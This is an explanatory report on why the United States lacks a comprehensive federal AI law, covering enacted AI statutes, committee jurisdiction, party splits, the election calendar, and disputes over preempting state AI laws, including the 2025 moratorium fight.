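# Why the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law

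## What Congress has passed, what it has not, and how AI bills die

Congress has legislated on AI many times since 2017, mostly to fund research, organize the government's own use of the technology, or address a particular harm. None of these laws sets general requirements that companies across the economy must meet before they build or sell an AI system. The European Union adopted such a law, the AI Act, in 2024, and several American states have written their own rules. Presidents have set much of federal AI policy by executive order. Observers of Congress variously attribute the lack of a general federal law to overlapping committees, party conflict, the election calendar, disagreement over whether federal law should override state law, industry lobbying, and a technology that changes faster than legislators can write laws.

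"Comprehensive AI legislation" means a federal statute that sets general duties for AI developers or users across many uses. Even a strict law does not count if it covers only one harm, sector or government program. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) defines it similarly, as law that imposes broad consumer protections and company requirements for AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Laurie Harris, Congressional Research Service, June 2025) reported that no federal statute established broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were AI provisions inside spending or defense laws.

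### What did pass

Harris called the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 arguably the most expansive of these laws. It created a federal office to support AI work, a committee to coordinate agencies and an outside advisory committee, and it directed the National Science Foundation to support a network of AI research institutes. Like most of the other laws, it doesn't require private developers to do anything.

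| Law | How it passed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Inside the defense authorization for 2021 | Coordination and research by federal agencies |
| AI in Government Act of 2020 | Inside a year-end spending law | A federal AI center of excellence; guidance to agencies on using AI |
| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | On its own | AI research and work on technical standards at science agencies |
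| AI Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act (2022) | On its own | Training for federal purchasing staff |
| Advancing American AI Act (2022) | Inside the defense authorization for 2023 | Public inventories of agencies' AI uses; privacy and civil rights safeguards in AI contracts |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | On its own | Criminal penalties for publishing sexual images without consent; removal by platforms within 48 hours of notice |

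The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only law in the table that puts duties on private companies, and it concerns intimate images, real or AI-made. *From Proposal to Passage*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, counted 27 laws in 14 states between 2023 and 2025 with implications for private AI developers and deployers, but only one federal law.

Congress has added little AI law in 2026. Tech Policy Press reported that the annual defense authorization, enacted in December 2025, included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. A large spending law followed in February. *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* (Pagano, Rickhoff et al., 2026) lists its AI provisions, which include a briefing on AI-generated robocalls, guidance on preparing agencies' data for AI, and encouragement to the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effect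 on jobs. Nearly all of these instructions are in the explanatory statement that accompanies the law, not in the statute itself. The National Archives' *Public Laws* lists 77 laws for 2026 up to November 23, and none has AI in its title. Titles are weak evidence, since a law with any title can contain an AI clause, but a hand-picked tracker also shows little enacted legislation. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm updated in August, lists only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted.

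### The route of a bill

Introducing a bill takes a member almost no effort. The chamber then refers the bill to a committee of jurisdiction, the one responsible for its subject. A broad AI bill covers many subjects, so it may go to several committees. When Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered a package of AI measures, the trade outlet PYMNTS (2026) noted that it fell to multiple House committees and looked like a placeholder for the next Congress.

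The committee's chair then decides whether the committee acts on the bill. If the chair schedules a markup, members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Markup can go quickly when there is little opposition. In one session in 2026, the House Science Committee advanced ten bipartisan AI bills on subjects such as research access, workforce development and data center energy standards, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

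An approved bill goes onto a calendar, a list of bills waiting for floor action with no set dates. Party leaders choose which bills reach the floor. The House can normally pass a bill by a simple majority. In the Senate, senators can filibuster a bill by keeping debate open, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. No party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a contested bill needs votes from both parties.

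Both chambers must also pass the same text. In 2026, two AI-related bills each passed one chamber. In January, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. In June, the House passed the KIDS Act, a child-safety package with disclosure rules for chatbots. Neither is among the laws the National Archives had recorded by November 23.

Finally, the president can sign or veto the bill. A veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override it. If the president does neither for ten days (excluding Sundays) while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law anyway. A bipartisan housing bill became law this way in July 2026 (CBS News, *Bipartisan housing bill automatically becomes law after Trump refuses to sign it*, 2026). That act is 139 pages long, which suggests that large domestic bills can still become law through the ordinary process, at least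 sometimes. Any bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it and start over. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Reconciliation and must-pass bills

Legislators have two common ways to improve a measure's odds. One is budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending or revenue. The resulting bill gets limited debate in the Senate and needs only a simple majority to pass. The 2025 reconciliation act became law this way on July 4 of that year, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final*.

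The price is the Byrd Rule. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy purpose, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A duty to test AI models before release, say, would change what companies do and hardly touch the federal budget. It is close to the textbook case of what the rule excludes. (Backers of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws tried reconciliation all the same.)

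The other way is to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to pass every year, such as the defense authorization or a spending law. Must-pass bills still face the filibuster, but they are guaranteed a vote, and sinking the whole bill over one clause would be politically damaging. Much of lawmaking now works this way, judging by the page counts in the National Archives' list. Four spending laws account for 797 of the 1,126 pages of statute that Congress had produced in 2026 by November 23, and the housing act accounts for another 139. The other 72 laws average under three pages each and cover matters such as land transfers, a time capsule, and a museum's landmark status.

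Attaching AI provisions to a must-pass bill has limits too, because the bill's managers have a reason to drop any rider that threatens its passage. By October 2026, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2027 had passed the House and come out of the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Congress was still working on it a month later, when Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged members to keep AI chip rules out of the bill in a column titled *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), "clean" being the usual word for a must-pass bill without riders. Research programs and reporting requirements are easy to attach because few people object to them, while general duties on a whole industry would have organized opponents.

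### Counting the dead bills

One attempt to measure where AI bills fail comes from Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, who presented a poster at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, under the heading "Why is there no AI Safety Law in the United States?" (The formal title is *From Proposals to Enactment*.) They collected 150 AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 and sorted them by where they ended up. Committees stalled 89 of them, or 59.3%. Another 26 saw no action after introduction, 14 expired, 13 sat on a calendar, and Congress voted down one. Three passed, none of them on AI safety. The authors then computed an "action rate":

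action rate = (bills passed + bills declined) / bills proposed

They put it at 4.23% for AI bills, compared with 6.25% for all bills, and concluded that the country has enough proposals but too little legislative action.

The general picture is plausible, but the poster's numbers are inconsistent. The endpoints add up to 146, not 150. The flow chart also has a box labeled "End" containing four bills, which are the three that passed and the one that was declined. Counting those four twice would bring the total to exactly 150, so a double count seems the most likely explanation, though this is a guess. The 4.23% action rate is also wrong. Four outcomes in 150 bills is 2.7%, and no whole number of bills out of 150 gives 4.23%, since six is 4.0% and seven is 4.7%.

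Correcting the rate makes AI bills look worse, but the counts are tiny, so the correction may not help the paper's case much. If AI bills reached an outcome as often as all bills do, a sample of 150 should contain about nine that did. Four or fewer would occur by chance roughly 4% of the time. The printed rate implies about six, and six or fewer would occur by chance about one time in six.

A bigger problem is that the sample is incomplete. Hatz and colleagues cite 88 AI-related bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023, so 150 bills cannot be close to the full set for nearly nine years. Khan and colleagues found three that passed, while the Congressional Research Service counted close to 30 over almost the same period. Much of the difference is probably AI provisions inside defense and spending laws, the most successful route for passing AI legislation.

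The poster's most surprising claim is that having more sponsors makes a bill more likely to stall. Khan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a model of how each of several factors shifts the odds of an outcome, here that a bill stalls. Of the twelve factors they used, including subject, chamber, the sponsor's party and the number of sponsors, only the number of sponsors was statistically significant, with a coefficient of 0.81 and a p-value of 0.027.

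Running twelve tests makes a chance finding more likely, so the paper reports using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The corrected threshold is 0.0042, and the finding's p-value of 0.027 almost certainly fails it. The printed p-values probably don't already include the correction. The largest is 0.83, so undoing a twelvefold adjustment would put all the raw values below 0.07, a very strange result for a model in which only one factor is supposed to matter.

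The model of stalling is also hard to interpret because only three bills in the data passed, so it mostly compares one kind of failure with another. If "stalled" means the 89 bills stuck in committee, a bill with forty sponsors that gets a hearing and goes no further counts as stalled, while a bill that received no action does not.

Research on far more bills points the other way. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Pereira, Preti and colleagues, 2026) covered House and Senate bills from 1973 to 2025. In both chambers, bills with more cosponsors were more likely to pass that chamber. The paper does not claim that cosponsors cause passage, and the pattern should not be read that way. Some of the largest coalitions form around uncontroversial commemorative bills. Members also have a motive to join likely winners, because they can present cosponsoring a successful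 bill to voters as good work, as *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024) points out. Pereira and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the number of cosponsors mattered mainly for whether a committee considered the bill at all. For AI bills, which mostly die in committee, that would make a long list of sponsors a modest help, and nothing in this research suggests that it is a hindrance.

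### Most bills on any subject die

The low passage rate of AI bills, three in 150 or 2%, may not be unusual. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) reports that Congress enacted 2,513 of the nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, or 3.6%. At that rate, 150 bills would be expected to produce five or six laws, and three or fewer would pass by chance about one time in five. The comparison may also make AI bills look less successful than they are, because Congress now enacts fewer laws overall. The seven Congresses from 2001 to 2015 enacted about 360 each, while the present one had enacted 149 by November 23, 2026, with six weeks left.

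The failure of any particular AI bill in Congress needs no explanation specific to AI. AI bills pass more often in the states, where the Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that 219 of 1,065 (21%) became law in 2025.

The base rate alone does not explain why Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, however. Members introduce many bills to take a position or to have a text ready for later, and rival bills on the same subject cannot all pass. If Congress enacted one broad AI statute and let a hundred other AI bills die, the country would have a comprehensive law even though the enactment rate was only about 1%. A full explanation must also show why leaders of both parties have not pushed a broad AI bill through, as they did with housing.

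### The case for narrow bills

One reason Congress has not passed a broad AI law is that many people in and around it do not want one. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for years that AI is too general a technology for one law. He argues that consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law already apply to AI, as do the rules of sector regulators, and that Congress should fill particular gaps as they appear. Harris reports similar arguments from opponents of new regulation, who add that rules for a fast-changing technology are hard to get right, that compliance costs fall hardest on startups, and that the United States could lose its lead to China.

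A House task force of 24 members from both parties backed this view in December 2024, when it published 89 recommendations on AI. It favored regulating AI incrementally and sector by sector, and it advised Congress to ask first whether a problem is new to AI, to avoid duplicating existing law. Members who agree with this approach see the absence of a comprehensive statute as a choice rather than a failure.

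Supporters of a broad law reply that general rules would reduce legal uncertainty for developers and make the public more willing to trust AI. Florence G'sell of Stanford, whom Harris quotes, acknowledges that bad regulation could be counterproductive, but argues that governments cannot wait for complete information because by then it may be too late to change the technology's course.

A preference for narrow bills may well explain why leaders have not pushed a broad one, but it cannot explain why narrow bills also fail. Steptoe lists 27 measures under civil liberties and consumer protection, nearly all of them narrow, on subjects such as robocalls, election deepfakes, AI-assisted fraud, and copies of a performer's voice. Quite a few have sponsors from both parties. By August 2026, one had become law, one had passed a single chamber, and the other 25 had not moved past introduction.

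## Committees, party divisions and the election calendar

Congress divided its work among committees long before it began legislating on AI, so a broad AI bill may need several committee chairs to schedule it, while a narrow bill needs only one.

### Who has a claim on AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a guide for congressional staff called the *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). The guide's May 2026 edition lists fifteen committees with a stake in AI, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. The two chambers divide jurisdiction among their committees differently.

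| Part of AI policy | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | Commerce | Science |
| Consumer protection (Federal Trade Commission) | Commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| Export controls on chips and models | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Energy Department research | Energy and Natural Resources | Science |
| Cybersecurity of civilian infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
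| Military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services |

An AI bill might require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write safety tests, the Federal Trade Commission to penalize companies that skip them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security to block foreign sales of models that fail. The House would probably refer it to the Science, Energy and Commerce, and Foreign Affairs committees. The Senate normally refers a bill only to the committee with the largest claim, in this case Commerce, but the chair of Banking would expect a say and could obstruct the bill on the floor without one. Each chair also has a reason to hold out for a version that favors their own committee, since the committee that writes the first major law in a field tends to keep jurisdiction over it.

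Overlapping committee jurisdictions affect even routine oversight. In December 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked her committee and the Banking Committee to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a joint hearing (*Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*, Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Her committee oversees the secretary's office, and the Banking Committee oversees his department's export controls.

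In June 2026, House Republicans faced the question of which committee should lead on AI legislation. Jay Obernolte, who chairs the Science subcommittee responsible for the standards institute, had just published a draft AI framework with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who has a large say in what reaches the House floor, said he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation instead, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Scalise may have been protecting that committee's jurisdiction, or he may have disliked the draft. He favored overriding state AI laws but didn't say for how long, while Obernolte's draft would override them for only three years.

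### Going around the committees

Chuck Schumer had tried another route in 2023, when he was Senate majority leader. He announced a framework for AI legislation in June, and over the summer he and three colleagues held three closed briefings to make senators comfortable with the technology, as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. In the autumn, senators heard from company executives, researchers and advocates at the closed AI Insight Forums instead of at the usual committee hearings.

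The forums led to a roadmap, which Schumer published in May 2024 with one other Democrat and two Republicans. It urged Congress to spend at least $32 billion on AI. Jalonick (2024), of the Associated Press, reported this as a three-year total, while Axios described it as an annual goal for non-defense work. The roadmap made recommendations but contained no bill to vote on. The four senators hoped it would help "inform consideration of bipartisan AI legislation," according to a statement carried by DRG News (2024).

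So Schumer bypassed the committees only for the learning stage. He had expected each of them to contribute from the start, and the roadmap left them to draft individual bills rather than one package. They had less than eight months left in that Congress, and a presidential election fell within that time. The Senate Commerce Committee had to reschedule its AI markup several times, and the process produced no statute.

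The committee explanation does not easily account for what happened after Commerce eventually approved several AI bills. One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given a permanent legal basis to the federal institute that tests AI models. It had sponsors from both parties and support from industry, and it needed the approval of only one Senate committee. It still failed, because a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, kept it out of the must-pass bills at the end of the year.

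Congress can pass laws that cross committee lines when its leaders want them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 combined factory subsidies, a tax credit and research programs, which fall under different committees. Overlapping jurisdiction gives more people a chance to delay an AI bill, and this probably matters most when no leader is pushing for the bill.

### A committee just for AI

Several Democrats want a new committee on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a bipartisan select committee to cover subjects including national security, jobs, children, elections and energy demand, according to his office. Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar call in September 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

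After the midterms, the idea became part of a leadership contest. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer to lead the new Democratic majority, and on November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. He suggested a select committee to "complement" the existing ones (Sen. John Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, arguing that AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026). He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science. Schumer's spokesperson answered that Schumer had been preparing an AI agenda for months with the incoming committee chairs.

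Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set limits on AI quickly, as the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Whether a select committee would speed things up depends on its powers, because it may or may not be able to send bills to the floor. The Senate's Intelligence Committee is a select committee and writes a bill every year, while its Special Committee on Aging can only study and hold hearings. An AI committee of the Intelligence type would take work away from sitting chairs, who would have to be persuaded to give it up. One of the Aging type would threaten nobody, but its proposals would go back to the same chairs. (Cruz has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill for an outside commission to advise Congress on AI, according to News From The States, which would cost no chair anything.)

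Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both say existing committees would keep their role. Their versions would therefore add expertise and attention, which senators seem to lack, but would do little to reduce the number of people who can stop a bill.

### Party divisions

The parties disagreed openly about AI in September 2026, after leaders of AI companies warned publicly about the dangers of their own products. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately" (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Cantwell called for strong federal standards with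 independent testing, and in October she published principles that give the federal government a role in that testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

This kind of dispute is hard to settle by compromise because Johnson and Cantwell disagree about whether companies should have new legal duties at all. The leaders of Senate Commerce also hold very different positions. Cruz, the chair, published a "light-touch" plan in September 2025, with a draft bill for a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies try out products under relaxed rules (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025). *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he called standards a "code word for regulation" at one hearing.

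Neither party is united. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no solution that would get a vote. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write rules first, some of which Congress could then put into law.

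Another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, was negotiating with the White House over her own package. Trump and Cruz seemed reluctant to back it, partly because the House had already advanced a different child-safety package, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

Democrats split over Trahan's draft with Obernolte. In December 2025, House Democrats had set up an AI commission led by Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, with the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee also serving as co-chairs (Route Fifty, *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*, 2025). The commission refused to support Trahan's draft on the day it came out, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties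 Union opposed the draft's preemption of state laws. Lieu later said that the commission spoke only for itself. By September, Jeffries was citing Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

Some positions don't follow party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI firms, and within days Trump said he would discuss government stakes with the companies.

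### Two tests of the party explanation

If party conflict were the whole story, members would seldom write AI bills together. They do it all the time.

| Sponsors | Main idea | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Public safety frameworks from large developers; temporary preemption | Before the House, without enough support |
| Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department program to test advanced AI | Sponsors seeking a vote |
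| Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | A "kill switch" for powerful models; federal power to order shutdowns | Lieu seeking support |
| John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | AI innovation and accountability | Text not public |
| Cantwell (D), Todd Young (R), Blackburn (R), Hickenlooper (D) | Legal authority for the federal AI standards center | Back in the Senate since February |

Sponsorship by one member of each party shows only that two members agree. These bills do quite different things, and Roll Call found that none had a critical mass of support. Thune's bill is the clearest example. As Senate majority leader, he controls the floor schedule, and Cruz was working on the bill with him. An earlier version had cleared committee in the previous Congress. Even so, Thune told reporters he would have to see "if it gets any traction."

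The second test is one-party control. Republicans have held the House, the Senate and the White House since January 2025. With 53 Senate seats, they needed seven Democrats to overcome a filibuster on most bills, which reasonably explains why the Senate didn't pass a comprehensive AI law. But the House could have passed a Republican AI bill without any Democratic votes. It passed the KIDS Act, but no bill setting general duties for AI companies.

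Republicans are divided, and many of them don't want such duties. This explains that record better than conflict with Democrats does. NPR reported in September that Republicans lacked a consensus on the right approach. Roll Call reported that Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week, even though alarm was at its height.

### Bills that expire

Unfinished bills expire every two years because voters elect a whole new House. Only about a third of Senate seats are up for election at a time, but unfinished Senate bills expire on the same schedule. A bill that expires also loses any committee approval it had, and the next chair may be less supportive.

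The Future of AI Innovation Act shows how much that can matter. Cantwell co-sponsored it and chaired Senate Commerce when the committee approved it in 2024. Cruz regarded it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach, and during the markup he offered an amendment to replace it with a ten-year moratorium on President Biden's AI executive order and anything similar. No other senator supported him. Republicans then won the Senate, the bill expired when that Congress ended, and Cruz became chair. Young, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, had promised in December 2024 to bring it back and offered to rename it if that would help. Its sponsors announced the new version on February 26, 2026, almost fourteen months after the new Congress began (*Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation*, Sen. John Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The election calendar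 doesn't explain most of that delay.

Congress also loses legislating time before an election. In July 2024, Cantwell still hoped to mark up AI bills at the end of the month, with few working days left before the August recess, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024). Schumer later said that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, and that Senate Republicans backed out after the election. This is Schumer's account, but Republicans had a clear incentive to wait, because they had just won the Senate and the presidency and within weeks could write any bill on better terms.

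In June 2026, five months before the election, Lieu said his commission would have a framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control." NPR reported in September that Democrats appeared ready to wait.

Congress had little time in any case. The AI companies issued their warnings in the week when most members were about to leave Washington until after the election. Two weeks later the Senate began its last week before the midterms, and the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026). Thune had already put off bills on cryptocurrency and college sports until mid-September, along with a possible party-line spending bill (Semafor, *Republicans punt Trump's difficult agenda to fall*, 2026). The House had passed three of the twelve annual spending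 bills and the Senate none (Lee, *On the Hill*, 2026), and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11.

The election calendar explains only part of the delay, because an approaching election should also hurry the party that expects to lose. Republicans knew in September that they might have only a few months of full control left, and Blackburn wanted to finish her package before the end of the year. But Johnson and Trump, who opposed new restrictions on the companies, had no reason to rush.

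Years without federal elections are an even harder test of the calendar explanation. In 2023 the Senate mostly studied AI. In 2025, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act but no general AI law. Major bills have also passed in election years, including the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022 and the housing act in July 2026. The calendar may still matter if big bills take more than a year to write, because even those begun in a year without an election would then run into one. That argument fits Schumer's effort, which began in June 2023 and collapsed in the last weeks of 2024. It fits 2025 less well, because the majority's leaders had no broad bill close to a vote.

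### What the midterms changed

When Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, they gain the committee chairs, control of the floor schedule and the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations of AI companies and chipmakers that members say they will open. Democrats can open these investigations without Republican votes or the president's signature, but they would generally need both to pass a law.

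Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 voted together, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Hawley, Young, Thune and Cruz have each worked on AI bills with Democrats, but it's hard to imagine one bill that suits both Hawley and Cruz.

Democrats would first have to agree among themselves. Hickenlooper has said that frontier models need regulation, as nuclear weapons and airplanes do, but he also wants to compete with China (Gioino, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, 2026). He has suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes itself more capable without human control. Van Hollen wants such a ban, mandatory independent evaluations, and liability for developers. Schumer's office promises "comprehensive legislation" but has given few details. A count that Giella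 cited on November 23 had 16 senators supporting Schumer, six supporting Van Hollen, three opposing Schumer without backing another candidate, and about 31 who had not clearly taken a side.

If Trump vetoes a bill, an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House when everyone votes. In the Senate, eleven Republicans would have to join 56 Democrats. Budget reconciliation avoids the filibuster but not the veto. Trump could also let a bill become law without signing it, as he did with the housing act.

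Democrats could instead put AI rules into a must-pass bill, which would be harder to veto. That has worked once. In December 2020, Trump vetoed the defense authorization bill containing the National AI Initiative Act for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him with many Republican votes. But that act imposed no duties on AI companies, and few Republicans had reason to oppose it.

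## The dispute over state laws and legal liability

Members of Congress who agree on what to require of AI companies often disagree about what should happen to the laws states have already passed. Congress can choose how much of state law to override.

A federal floor sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. A federal ceiling also bars states from setting stricter rules. Nutrition labels come close to this model, since a state can't require a different nutrition panel on most packaged food. When people in Congress argue about "preemption" of AI laws, they usually mean a ceiling.

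Supporters of a ceiling want companies to follow one set of rules and don't want California setting policy for the whole country. Opponents point out that states have acted while Congress has not. They also worry that Congress would set the standard too low and leave it there for years.

### Four possible deals

Suppose, using invented numbers, that rules on frontier developers are scored from 0 to 10 for strictness, with a weak federal law scoring 2 and a strong one scoring 7. A developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so in practice the strictest state's rules on building and testing it apply everywhere. If the federal law sets a floor, the developer must follow the stricter of the federal rule and that state's rule, but if it sets a ceiling, only the federal rule applies.

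| Federal law | Rule if no state has acted | Rule if the strictest state scores 5 | Supporters of strict rules, once states have acted | Companies, once states have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | (starting point) | (starting point) |
| Weak floor | 2 | 5 | Little change | Slightly worse: one more set of rules |
| Weak ceiling | 2 | 2 | Worse | Better |
| Strong floor | 7 | 7 | Better | Worse |
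| Strong ceiling | 7 | 7 | Depends | Depends |

Once states have acted, a strong ceiling is the only package that both sides might prefer to no federal law. Supporters get stricter rules now but lose the chance for states to go further later. Companies get stricter rules too, but only one set of them. Let *f* be the federal score and *s* the strictest state's score. Let *v* be what supporters think the states' freedom is worth, and *u* what companies think a single set of rules is worth, both on the same scale. Both sides gain only if

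v < f − s < u

If *v* is 1 and *u* is 3, a federal score of 7 satisfies both sides because it exceeds the state's score by 2 points, which is between *v* and *u*. If *v* is larger than *u*, no federal standard satisfies both sides.

State laws raise the federal score needed for a deal. With the same values of *v* and *u*, a federal score of 2 would have been enough if no state had acted. Once a state reaches 5, the federal score must be between 6 and 8.

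California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Colorado's 2024 law instead addressed discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The legislature postponed the law's effective date in 2025. A federal ceiling on state regulation that covered only the building of frontier models would do little for an employer or bank worried about a law like Colorado's.

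State laws should also make a single set of rules more valuable to companies, though perhaps only slightly for frontier developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the leading state bills of 2025 shared several important features, including a duty to publish safety protocols. A company that complies with California's law has already done much of the work needed to comply with New York's.

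### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget reconciliation bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, without putting federal rules in their place. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterward that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no because of it, which would have defeated the bill.

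In the Senate, the moratorium conflicted with the Byrd Rule because a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that states would have to comply to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays to extend internet service. In theory, a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money.

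Cruz later tied the condition to $500 million in new broadband funding, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, let it stay in the bill. Maria Cantwell argued that the wording still put the program's original $42 billion at risk.

Cruz then needed votes for the moratorium, but Marsha Blackburn objected to it, partly because her state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption would not protect a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics expected companies to use that phrase against almost any state law.

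Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025, with Thom Tillis voting no.

The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it because, once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, he and his allies had nothing to gain by staying on the losing side. The vote also didn't test support for a ceiling on state laws paired with strict federal rules. The moratorium paired a ceiling with no federal rules, which is the worst possible offer to anyone who values state laws. The vote does show that the dispute divides Republicans as well as the two parties, because Blackburn and several colleagues had laws in their own states to defend.

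### The defense bill and the White House plan

Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defense authorization, a must-pass bill. Steve Scalise said they were considering adding preemption to the bill, and President Trump called for a single federal standard. Democrats, many state attorneys general and some Republican governors objected. In early December Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final text.

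The defense bill still needed 60 votes in the Senate. Its managers had little reason to risk the bill over a clause that 99 senators had voted against five months earlier, even if many of those votes were tactical.

Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, in which he also directed his advisers to draft legislation. In recommendations published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection, along with control over zoning and their own use of AI. The White House also opposed a new federal AI regulator. The proposal is close to the weak ceiling in the illustration, and Congress has not enacted it.

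### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered more in exchange for preemption. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but laws on how people use or deploy AI would stay in force.

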